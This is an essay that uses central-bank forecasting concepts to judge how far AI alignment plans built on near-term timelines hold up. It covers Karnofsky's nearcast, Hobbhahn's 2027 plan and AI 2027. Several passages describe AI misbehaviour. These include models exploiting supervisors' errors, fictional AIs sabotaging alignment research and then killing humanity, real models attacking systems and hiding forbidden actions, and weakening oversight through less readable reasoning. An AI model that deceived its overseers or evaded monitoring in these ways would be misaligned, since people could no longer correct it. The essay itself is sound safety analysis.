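# How far to trust alignment plans built on one near-term AI scenario: lessons from central banks and financial regulators

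## Forecasts that rest on an assumption, and why alignment planners use them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Researchers in the field worry most about systems so capable that people could no longer correct a mistake.

Alignment planners worry most about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to start from an assumed future. Many assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, in a world much like today's (the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky calls this nearcasting). This lets them say which companies will matter, roughly how the models will work and how much time is left, and then work out which experiments to fund first. But a plan that is well reasoned within its scenario can still be bad advice if the future turns out differently.

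Central banks and financial regulators also act on assumed futures. They have a settled vocabulary for doing so, and most of it carries over.

### The terms, by way of a street fair

A conditional forecast states what will happen if certain inputs follow an assumed course, called the conditioning path. For example, a town committee planning a summer street fair has to order food and hire a stage ten days ahead, before anyone knows the weather. "If the day stays dry, 4,000 people will come" is a conditional forecast. Its conditioning path is the assumed weather, dry all day and 27 degrees by mid-afternoon. For a central bank, the inputs might be energy prices or interest rates.

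The committee may think rain quite likely and still stand by its 4,000. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) explains that in economics too, a conditional forecast may rest on assumptions that the forecaster does not believe, whereas an unconditional forecast is a prediction from everything the forecaster knows. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote the review for the Bank of England after it missed the inflation surge of 2022.

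When the committee prints 4,000 in its notice to stallholders, that number becomes the central forecast (also called the central projection), the single path an institution publishes as its baseline. Stallholders will tend to remember the number and forget that it depends on an assumption.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. In one scenario for the fair, a storm breaks at two o'clock, the stage crew cuts the power, families go home and the food stalls are left with unsold stock. This becomes an alternative scenario when it is compared with the dry-day baseline to show what changes if the weather assumption is wrong. People in AI use the word more loosely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes its long scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the scenario is itself the plan.

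In finance, a stress test calculates a firm's losses and remaining capital under an assumed severe scenario. The committee can do a simple one for its fair. It has $30,000 in the bank, and a washout would cost $12,000 in refunds, $9,000 for the stage and $5,000 in spoiled food, leaving $4,000. That may or may not be enough to hold a fair next year, but the committee can work out the figure without knowing the odds of a storm.

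For the odds, the committee would want something like "20% that rain starts before noon, 30% that it starts later, 50% that it stays dry". AI timelines are likewise estimates, best given as probability distributions, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters use different levels, which makes their dates hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, uses the point at which AI has transformative effects on the world, and argues that the lasting disagreement among experts should leave most people with a wide distribution. Even forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions. By Ord's reading, Daniel Kokotajlo, among the best known of them, gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that.

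After the fair, the committee can do an ex-post evaluation, which means comparing a past forecast or scenario with what happened and finding the sources of the difference. Suppose it rained and 900 people came. The committee can redo its forecast using the actual weather. If its method then gives 950, the weather assumption was the problem. If it gives 2,500, the committee also misjudged how people behave in the rain, and a better weather forecast would not have fixed that. Bernanke recommends the same exercise to central banks, which can rebuild an old forecast as if they had known the conditioning path in advance and then attribute the remaining error to the model or to human judgement.

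### Three questions to ask of a scenario

Readers who argue about a scenario-based plan are often arguing about different things. It helps to separate three questions:

1. How likely is the scenario?
2. Do the conclusions follow from it?
3. Do the conclusions survive if the scenario is wrong?

Most of the effort in a careful plan goes into making the conclusions follow. An invented case shows how little this says about whether they survive. A foundation can pay for one project, and its scenario has powerful AI arriving in two years. It can build monitoring tools for today's models or start a training programme for new researchers, who will need several years to become useful. Score the benefits in arbitrary points:

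| Project | AI arrives in two years | AI arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools, if they do not carry over to later models | 10 | 1 |
| Monitoring tools, if they do carry over | 10 | 7 |
| Training programme | 0 | 8 |

In the two-year scenario, the tools score ten points and the alternative scores zero. The argument for the tools is the same whether or not they would carry over to the models of the 2030s, so checking that argument can't show which row of the table is true. Finding that out requires a separate study of the ten-year scenario.

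Whether the tools carry over also determines how sure the foundation must be of its dates. Let *p* be the probability of arrival in two years, and suppose ten years is the only other possibility. If the tools do not carry over, their expected value is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), against 8(1 − *p*) for the training programme, so the tools are the better choice only when *p* exceeds 7/17, or about 41%. If they do carry over, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A rough estimate of *p* is therefore enough if the tools carry over, but otherwise the foundation is betting heavily on a probability it does not know well.

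And the number moves. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the newsletter edition of Ord's essay, reproduces a graph in which the average forecast of the time left until human-level AI, on the prediction site Metaculus, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. (The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work.)

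None of this favours late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. The slowest came from the general public and from superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders predicted slightly too much progress. A planner who had built everything around arrival in the 2040s would also have been relying on a single scenario, and a worse one by Todd's scoring.

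### How planners get stuck

Scenario lock-in means keeping conclusions drawn from one assumed path after evidence or argument should have led planners to reconsider them. Keeping a plan is not in itself lock-in, since often nothing relevant has changed. Competent people with deadlines drift into lock-in even when they aren't stubborn, and Bernanke's review illustrates this well.

At the Bank of England, each quarterly forecast starts from the previous one. Staff adjust it for new data and for changes in the conditioning path, and policymakers add their own judgements, usually on top of those from earlier rounds. Bernanke grants that gradual adjustment is usually sensible. But when the structure of the economy shifts, a series of small corrections can keep the forecast looking reasonable while the underlying model goes wrong, and no single round prompts anyone to ask whether to start again.

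Starting again also takes a lot of work. Bernanke found that staff were so busy producing the current forecast that they had too little time to repair the models and software behind it. The poor tools then slowed each forecast, which left even less time for repairs. Staff also struggled to fit in alternative scenarios.

The same pressure affects AI forecasting on a much smaller scale. *AI 2027* is a detailed 2025 scenario in which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI coding agents speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In the comments under Ord's essay, a co-author of the scenario explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. When his view moved to 2028, changing a near-final draft "would have been a lot of work". The co-author adds that the team still found 2027 plausible, and sees nothing wrong with choosing a date well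 inside one's range and being open about it. That is a fair defence, and the quarterly updates suggest that the forecasters themselves did not stay fixed on 2027, though a reader who planned around the year in the title might have.

The problem is harder to see when forecasters share a model, because agreement among independent forecasters is ordinarily a reason for confidence. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2004 to 2023 with those of the roughly 30 professional forecasters whom the UK Treasury surveys, and found that the two were closely aligned, including in their errors. She suggests one possible reason is that both took their path for interest rates from the expectations built into market prices. Those expectations have a poor record. In 2010–11, for instance, markets expected a tightening that never came. Bernanke attributes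 most of the recent errors to worldwide shocks that hardly anyone could have foreseen, so the matching errors do not prove that a shared assumption caused them. Even so, thirty forecasts built on one conditioning path should count as considerably fewer than thirty opinions. The same would apply to a dozen alignment plans that all took their dates from one published timeline.

### Why detailed stories feel likely

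The remaining cause is that readers overestimate how probable specific stories are, and a scenario has to be specific to be useful.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken, very bright, and a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

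The error persisted despite efforts to remove it. When people were asked which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and who rated each statement on a scale, the share fell to 36%. When the description was cut to "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly, so the error came from how well the added detail matched the full description.

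Critics have long objected that people hear "probable" or "and" in an everyday sense and so make no logical error. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. FORRT's register of replications, in its entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The replication found no support for the ambiguity explanation, and the effect held for Linda but not for a second character, James. The conjunction fallacy is therefore real but not universal, and it seems to depend on the story.

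For planners, the more telling experiment in Tversky and Kahneman involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

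Tversky and Kahneman's explanation applies directly to conditional forecasts. The probability that a cause and its effect both occur is P(cause) × P(effect, given the cause). People find it natural to judge the second factor, and that higher figure raises their estimate of the whole. They hear "if Russia invades, relations will surely break down", agree, and forget to multiply by the chance of an invasion. The error grows as a scenario gets longer. Ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, have about an 11% chance of all coming true.

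The 11% is the probability of that exact chain of events. It does not imply that early AI is improbable, because many other chains may lead to the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to judge probability.

### Why compare alignment with central banking

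Central bankers have to act on forecasts because a change in interest rates affects the economy with what Milton Friedman called "long and variable lags". A committee that waited to see inflation before acting would always act late. Alignment researchers are in much the same position, since work on a safety method that takes three years to develop has to start three years before anyone needs it. Central banks also publish their forecasts, and statistical offices publish what happened, so outsiders can compare the two. This has left a long public record of assumptions about the future that turned out to be wrong and of what the institutions did next.

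The main difference between central bank forecasts and AI scenarios is how often they can be tested. The Bank of England issues a forecast every quarter, so Coroneo had 40 quarters to work with when she tested its accuracy over 2014–2023. Even so, splitting the period in half left 20 observations in each part, few enough that she needed special statistical methods to avoid false results. Very powerful AI will arrive for the first time only once. Planners can score smaller predictions along the way, but they cannot average their errors over 40 arrivals, so the financial checks that depend on a long record will transfer poorly. Alignment planners could already work out what a plan is worth under a different scenario, because that requires no record.

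## Alignment plans that assume powerful AI arrives soon

Judging how useful a plan would be under a different scenario requires knowing which of its conclusions depend on which assumptions. Two plans are detailed enough to show this. Holden Karnofsky published the first as a series of posts in 2022, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote the second in January 2025.

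### Karnofsky's nearcast

In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, Karnofsky starts from the difficulty of saying what anyone should do about AI. He thought AI might make this the most important century ever, but many actions that help under one theory of how it will develop do harm under another. For example, a well-meaning company that races ahead of its rivals may help if the main danger is a reckless competitor, but it brings the danger closer if the main problem is that nobody knows how to make the systems safe.

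Such questions are hard to settle for a technology that may be decades away. Karnofsky therefore assumes that the key events, above all the development of transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology), happen in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's. In one version of this assumption, transformative AI arrives soon and comes from methods that AI companies already use. A nearcast makes an assumption about the state of the world, not the date, but this assumption favors an early date because a world 20 years off is less likely to resemble ours.

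He illustrates this with Magma, an invented company borrowed from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They train a model by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a wide range of tasks until it reliably earns the thumbs up, and they know little about what goes on inside it. They can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

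Karnofsky calls his reasons for nearcasting speculative. A nearcast gives planners a starting point, because once they know what they would do if the technology came now, they can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. It also focuses on worlds with little time to react, where planning ahead may help most. Finally, planners can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. He doesn't consider this a good feedback loop, but there are few others.

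He expects any nearcast to look silly in some ways in hindsight, and he would trust its conclusions far less than those of good natural science. He still thinks people do too little nearcasting. He thinks the evidence that people are hopeless at long-range prediction is thin, partly because past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. Much depends on judging which parts of a scenario are robust. For example, it is reasonable to predict that average temperatures will rise over several decades, but much harder to predict whether it will rain on a given day next month.

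Karnofsky thinks the Magma story is probably wrong about how fast AI will change the world. It assumes that transformative AI is a year away while the world still looks like today's, which would require extremely fast change, faster than he expects. He keeps this assumption because one dramatic decision is easier to think about than twenty small ones. A central banker would call this a conditional forecast based on a path the forecaster doubts, which is legitimate as long as readers remember that doubt.

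Karnofsky adapted the name "nearcast" from "nowcasting", and his example was a FiveThirtyEight projection of who would win an election held today. One reader objected that election and weather nowcasters have a record of success and decent feedback, while a nearcast has neither, so the similar name gives it credibility it hasn't earned. The complaint is fair. It does little to undermine the method, because Karnofsky admits the weak feedback himself, but someone who sees the word in a later post without that admission could reasonably assume that nearcasts have a track record.

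### What Magma should do

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that a very powerful system trained and used by Magma may pursue goals that nobody intended, but that if Magma holds back, someone less careful may build one anyway. Magma should therefore aim to develop systems safe enough to use, and then use them to lower the risk from everyone else, for example by strengthening defences and speeding up alignment research.

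Making powerful AI systems safe enough is hard because supervisors reward what looks good to them. When they misjudge, training can teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Karnofsky would like a model that pursues what people would want with full understanding, answers honestly, accepts correction and shutdown, and keeps its reasoning understandable. He sees no reliable way to train any of these properties, so he would try for all of them. He concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable, and that one of the biggest unknowns is how cautious the leading companies will be.

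A companion post on deployment adds a fictional international agency that tracks the most advanced projects and acts against dangerous ones. Before safe and powerful AI exists, Magma works on alignment and security and makes deals with rivals, including mergers, so that fewer of them feel pressure to rush. Magma and the agency must also decide what to share with whom, since knowing how to avoid misaligned AI often overlaps with knowing how to build powerful AI. Once it has a powerful system it can trust, Magma deploys it to protect against other people's unsafe systems. If this isn't enough, the agency may urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary.

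The companion post assumes that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other. Karnofsky chose this optimistic assumption to bring out as many strategies as possible. He concludes that alignment isn't a purely technical problem that independent researchers can solve, because so much depends on how the leading companies behave. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he reduced his advice to four parts, none of which requires knowing when powerful AI will arrive: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

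### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) gives 2027 as his median forecast for an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company without any loss in capability. In his scenario, AI companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. He argues that even people with later medians should give this scenario more than a 10% chance, so there should be a short-timeline plan, meaning one that assumes the critical capability arrives within a few years.

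He says his dates are broadly those of Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. He adds his own reasons, including the pace of the past decade and what the companies expect, but his plan and Kokotajlo's forecast are still not independent estimates of the date.

Hobbhahn imagines a company telling him that it will build such an AI by 2027 and will follow his plan if the plan delays it by no more than three months. This limit is much tighter than Magma's 6 to 24 months, and it rules out much of what Karnofsky recommends, including mergers, which few companies could negotiate in three months.

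Hobbhahn's plan needs at least two things to go right. The company must keep the model from being stolen or escaping, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly and successfully working against its developers. The company can then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and apply the results to the next model. Hobbhahn's other assumptions are mostly pessimistic. Researchers make no major breakthrough in alignment, governments pass no big new laws and sign no major treaties, and AI still comes from the current kind of model with a lot of trial-and-error training.

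He sorts the work into two layers. The first holds what he considers indispensable:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to what actually drives their behaviour
- monitoring that reasoning, and the models' actions
- controls designed to hold even if a model is trying to get around them
- a better understanding of when and why models deceive, with better tests for it
- strong security

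The second layer consists of improvements to today's alignment training, basic research (including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model), openness about companies' safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. Basic research ranks lower because Hobbhahn thinks working out the fundamentals first is too risky with two or three years left.

He admits that the plan doesn't specify how much risk a company should accept, and that he has no strong evidence that the defences would fail independently of one another. The plan is also inconsistent in places. He would have companies accept double the running cost to keep reasoning readable, and up to five times where the stakes are high, but a company that refuses to wait more than three months may refuse that expense too.

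His treatment of readable reasoning is the best developed part of the plan. He says he would change his view if training led models to reason in a language of their own, and he asks companies to share evidence of this as soon as they have it. He also says which defence would become the main one if reasoning stopped being readable. He gives few of his other assumptions a similar test or fallback.

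Readers objected to two points. One reader disputed Hobbhahn's claim that a plan missing any part of the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn softened the claim, saying the risk would be well above what he thinks humanity should accept, but far short of certain disaster.

The other point, from a reader who liked Hobbhahn's post, was that it assumes governments will not react in time and so leaves nearly everything to the companies. The reader thought this assumption reasonable but wanted a second plan that assumed governments would react in time, with demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior policymakers, and proposals ready for when a government becomes alarmed. As examples of governments responding quickly, the reader cited the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the jump in American official interest after ChatGPT. Hobbhahn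 replied that he would love to see such a plan.

Assuming that governments will be passive is cautious when the question is whether a company's own defences would be enough, but not when a funder is deciding what to pay for, because the funder would then drop work that might have made governments less passive. Central banks face a similar problem. The Bank of England has to take the world price of gas as given, but it would be odd for its policymakers to treat the interest rate they set as outside their control.

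### Which conclusions need the early date

The table lists the main conclusions of the two plans and the assumption each conclusion depends on most. The last column is a judgement about whether the conclusion would still hold if powerful AI arrived in, for example, 2040.

| Conclusion | Plan | Assumption it needs | Stands without the early date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put basic research behind tools that work now | Hobbhahn | Arrival in two or three years | No |
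| Train for honesty, acceptance of correction and the other safety properties together | Karnofsky | Training methods similar to today's | Yes, while the methods last |
| Make monitoring of written reasoning the main defence | Hobbhahn | Readable model reasoning | Yes, while reasoning stays readable |
| Rely mainly on the companies' own measures | Hobbhahn | Passive governments | Doubtful, since governments would have longer to act |
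| Use the first capable AI for safety research | Both | AI that helps with safety research | Yes |
| Arrange deals between companies, and an agency to monitor them | Karnofsky | Companies that can afford some delay | Yes, and there would be more time to arrange them |
| Protect models from theft | Both | Only that models become dangerous | Yes, though less urgently |

A later date directly invalidates only the first row, which is surprising given how much of the argument over such plans is about dates. A later date also weakens other rows indirectly, because it gives their assumptions more time to fail. If readable reasoning has an 85% chance of surviving each year (an invented figure), it has a 72% chance of lasting two years but only a 20% chance of lasting ten. A planner who moves to a later date can keep the monitoring conclusion only after separately checking the assumption that reasoning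 will stay readable.

The plan's other assumptions can also fail even if powerful AI arrives when expected. A planner who remembers only "AI is coming soon" will watch the timeline forecasts and may not notice that the models have changed. Karnofsky's wording, a world similar to today's, is a better guide to what to watch.

### The assumptions in December 2026

It is still unclear when powerful AI will arrive. Hobbhahn's date for AI that can replace a top researcher is 2027, which has not yet begun. That date looks somewhat early, because Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding, arguably a lower bar, is mid 2028. But nearly all the forecasts that Todd scored had been too slow, so a planner has no good reason to rule out 2027.

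Training methods have stayed similar enough for both plans. Companies still train large neural networks to predict text and then improve them by trial and error with feedback. But the amount of a model's reasoning that people can read has changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests, suggests that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

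This is the most useful result of the check because it comes close to the feedback loop that Karnofsky hoped for. In 2022 he listed understandable reasoning as something Magma should try to train for. In January 2025 Hobbhahn wrote that the field had been very lucky that much of the models' reasoning was readable, and he built his first line of defence on it. Less than two years later, that defence is weakening. Different people wrote the two plans, so some of the change between them may reflect the writers' views rather than changes in the world. Still, a planner who copied Hobbhahn's main defence in 2025 but left out his fallback would now need to repair the plan, even if AI arrives exactly on Hobbhahn's schedule.

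The record on governments is mixed. No international treaty limits frontier AI development, so that part of Hobbhahn's assumption has held. But AISI, which is part of the British government, tests frontier models before their release, so at least one government has early warning of what they can do. The warning doesn't guarantee that the government will act in time, but it does make the second plan, the one the reader asked for, look more worth writing.

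There is also some evidence that automation can help with safety work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding holes in the filters that stop people from using its models to develop chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system.

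Anthropic's result is encouraging and supports the modest version of the assumption, that AI can take over well-defined safety tasks. But it is little evidence that AI can do a century of research in a year. Searching for holes in a filter is unusually well suited to automation because a tester can usually see whether an attempt got through. Hobbhahn's plan needs AI to do research whose errors are much harder to spot, and which the AI may have some reason to get wrong.

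### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a choice much like the one in the first row of the table. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking a model into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts together produce its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that over the previous year the team turned toward work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also took up new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

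Most of the stated reasons for the eighteen-month timeline, which runs from December 2026 to June 2028, are not about powerful AI arriving early. One is that present-day safety work needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate what training will do to a model. Another is that less of models' reasoning is readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, which makes methods of looking inside a model more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

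Lindsey's further reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. However, the translations are not yet reliable enough to serve as a main line of defence.

Most of this would still hold if powerful AI arrived in 2040. Investigators would still have incidents to explain, and readable reasoning would still be in decline. The decision to slow the long programme would look worse, because the effort to fully understand neural networks would have had fourteen years to produce results. How much worse depends on whether the programme was making progress. If it had stalled, slowing it would lose little whenever powerful AI arrived. If it would have succeeded in the early 2030s, slowing it is right only if powerful AI comes first, or if the nearer-term work is worth more anyway. So the first disagreement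 to settle is about the programme's prospects, which researchers can study without forecasting when powerful AI will arrive.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that bear directly on whether powerful AI goes well. That two strong teams changed course in the same direction is some evidence that the older programme was struggling. But both teams work in a small field on similar models and could be making the same mistake. If the older programme turned out to be worth finishing, fewer experienced people would be left to pursue it.

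## AI 2027: a detailed scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* makes dozens of checkable predictions, many with dates and numbers, while Karnofsky and Hobbhahn make few. Its authors published it in April 2025, graded its first year in February 2026, and have revised their forecasts several times since publication. Few other AI scenarios have such a record of what their authors expected and how they scored themselves.

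### How the authors built it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* (2025), and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

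In AXRP's *50*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland points out that the authors couldn't simply choose the most likely event for every month. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any single month is that nothing wild happens, but the chance of at least one wild event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. So the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions and filled in details that they expected to get wrong. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop.

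The authors kept the year 2027 to avoid rewriting the story, as the co-author explained in a comment under Ord's essay and Lifland confirmed to AXRP. The co-author added that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee. Lifland's own median was around 2031.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later. These statements are consistent because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median, much as the most common income in a country is lower than the median income. The title gives the most likely year, but a planner who needs to know how much time there probably is should look at the median.

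### Two endings, and what they ask of alignment researchers

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 it makes progress on algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. In early 2027 its systems are close to automating coding, and China steals the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Over the rest of the year OpenBrain's systems improve themselves to superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

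In one ending, the race continues. The AIs build successors that share their goals, come to run almost everything, and in 2030 kill nearly all of humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and builds systems that do what people want. The authors thought the first ending was more likely.

Lifland says the good ending relies on luck. The authors tried to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't come up with international politics they found believable. Their failure is informative, though it could be due to their own limits as easily as to those of politics.

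*AI 2027* does not recommend a course of action, but Lifland says one of its purposes was to help people who agree with it prioritise their work. Someone who took the story literally would fund tools that can show whether a model is sabotaging research, because the committee's decision depends on that evidence. They would also fund security against theft, because the theft makes a pause so risky. They would not fund research that needs five years. These priorities are close to Hobbhahn's, which is unsurprising because his dates are broadly the same as Kokotajlo's.

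### The curve behind the date

AI 2027 came with several research supplements, including a forecasting model of when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the forecasting model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters used an 80% success rate.

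titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to the shape of the curve. The writer, a computational physicist who goes by that name online, worked through the case to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight. In it, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. After *n* doublings the time elapsed, in months, is

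4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never reaches 45, however large *n* gets, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting level of ability. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, the level Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need, takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead adds 36 doublings but only about eight months. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments. The curve is a poor guide to how far away the target is, because its forecast depends so little on what today's AI can do.

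titotal also found that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code, that the 10% had no uncertainty attached to it, and that the forecasters had done little to check the model against the past.

In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters acknowledged several of the errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the bugs and weak points the two critics raised, along with a few smaller improvements, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

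They defended the curve itself by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so the trend must steepen at some point if such an AI is possible with finite computing power. That is a good argument that the trend will eventually steepen, but it doesn't show that the steepening has already begun or that 10% per doubling is about right.

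They also argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone, because people have to act on some view of AI timelines anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, takes such a view even if they never put a number on it. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have no model at all, but a weaker one to titotal's narrower complaint that readers took the sophisticated-looking graphs as strong support for the story.

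According to Lifland, the timelines model mostly explained the authors' reasoning after the fact. It had a small influence on the spacing of events, but it didn't produce the year 2027, so a 27-month correction to the model didn't change the scenario. That protects the scenario from titotal's criticism, but it also means the model never gave the 2027 date much independent support.

### How the authors graded the first year

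In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and his colleagues converted each numerical prediction into a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from real software problems, gives a rough example. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. Assuming linear progress, the multiplier is 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

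The main result was that numerical measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined their scores. Grouping the predictions into categories before combining them gives between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two approaches differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. As an invented example, if those seven ran at 100% and the other eight at 53%, averaging all 15 would give 75%. Averaging five categories instead, with computing power as one and the other four at 53% each, would give 62%.

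The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to reschedule the scenario. In the story, the run from automated coding to superintelligence occupies 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives new dates. The authors did this for 65%, and the same arithmetic works for the other scores:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
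|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Categories, lowest result | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 predictions can be used to estimate progress at either 84% or 58% of the scenario's pace. At 84%, the scenario is a few months late, and a planner could reasonably carry on as before. At 58%, automated coding arrives more than a year late, which leaves enough time to train some new researchers.

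The authors had a sensible reason for preferring categories. They are less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what it will buy, and they can measure AI's abilities directly. But other people could defend other weights, and a grader who settles on weights with the results in view is always open to the suspicion of having picked the answer. (The authors' own best guess was slower than any row of the table. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slacken, which moved the run to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

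Some individual scores are just as sensitive. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph they published, which contained an error. Only the second comparison is relevant to someone who made a decision in 2025 because of that graph.

The most important score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, because the whole scenario depends on it. The graders marked this as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about where the scenario had begun. The available evidence was thin and conflicting. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate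 was that AI had doubled their coding speed.

The financial predictions had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

### How other people scored it

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from the autumn, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario. Everything predicted by the end of August had more or less happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted events took six months, a pace of about 83%, which is well above the scenario authors' own headline figure. The reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check.

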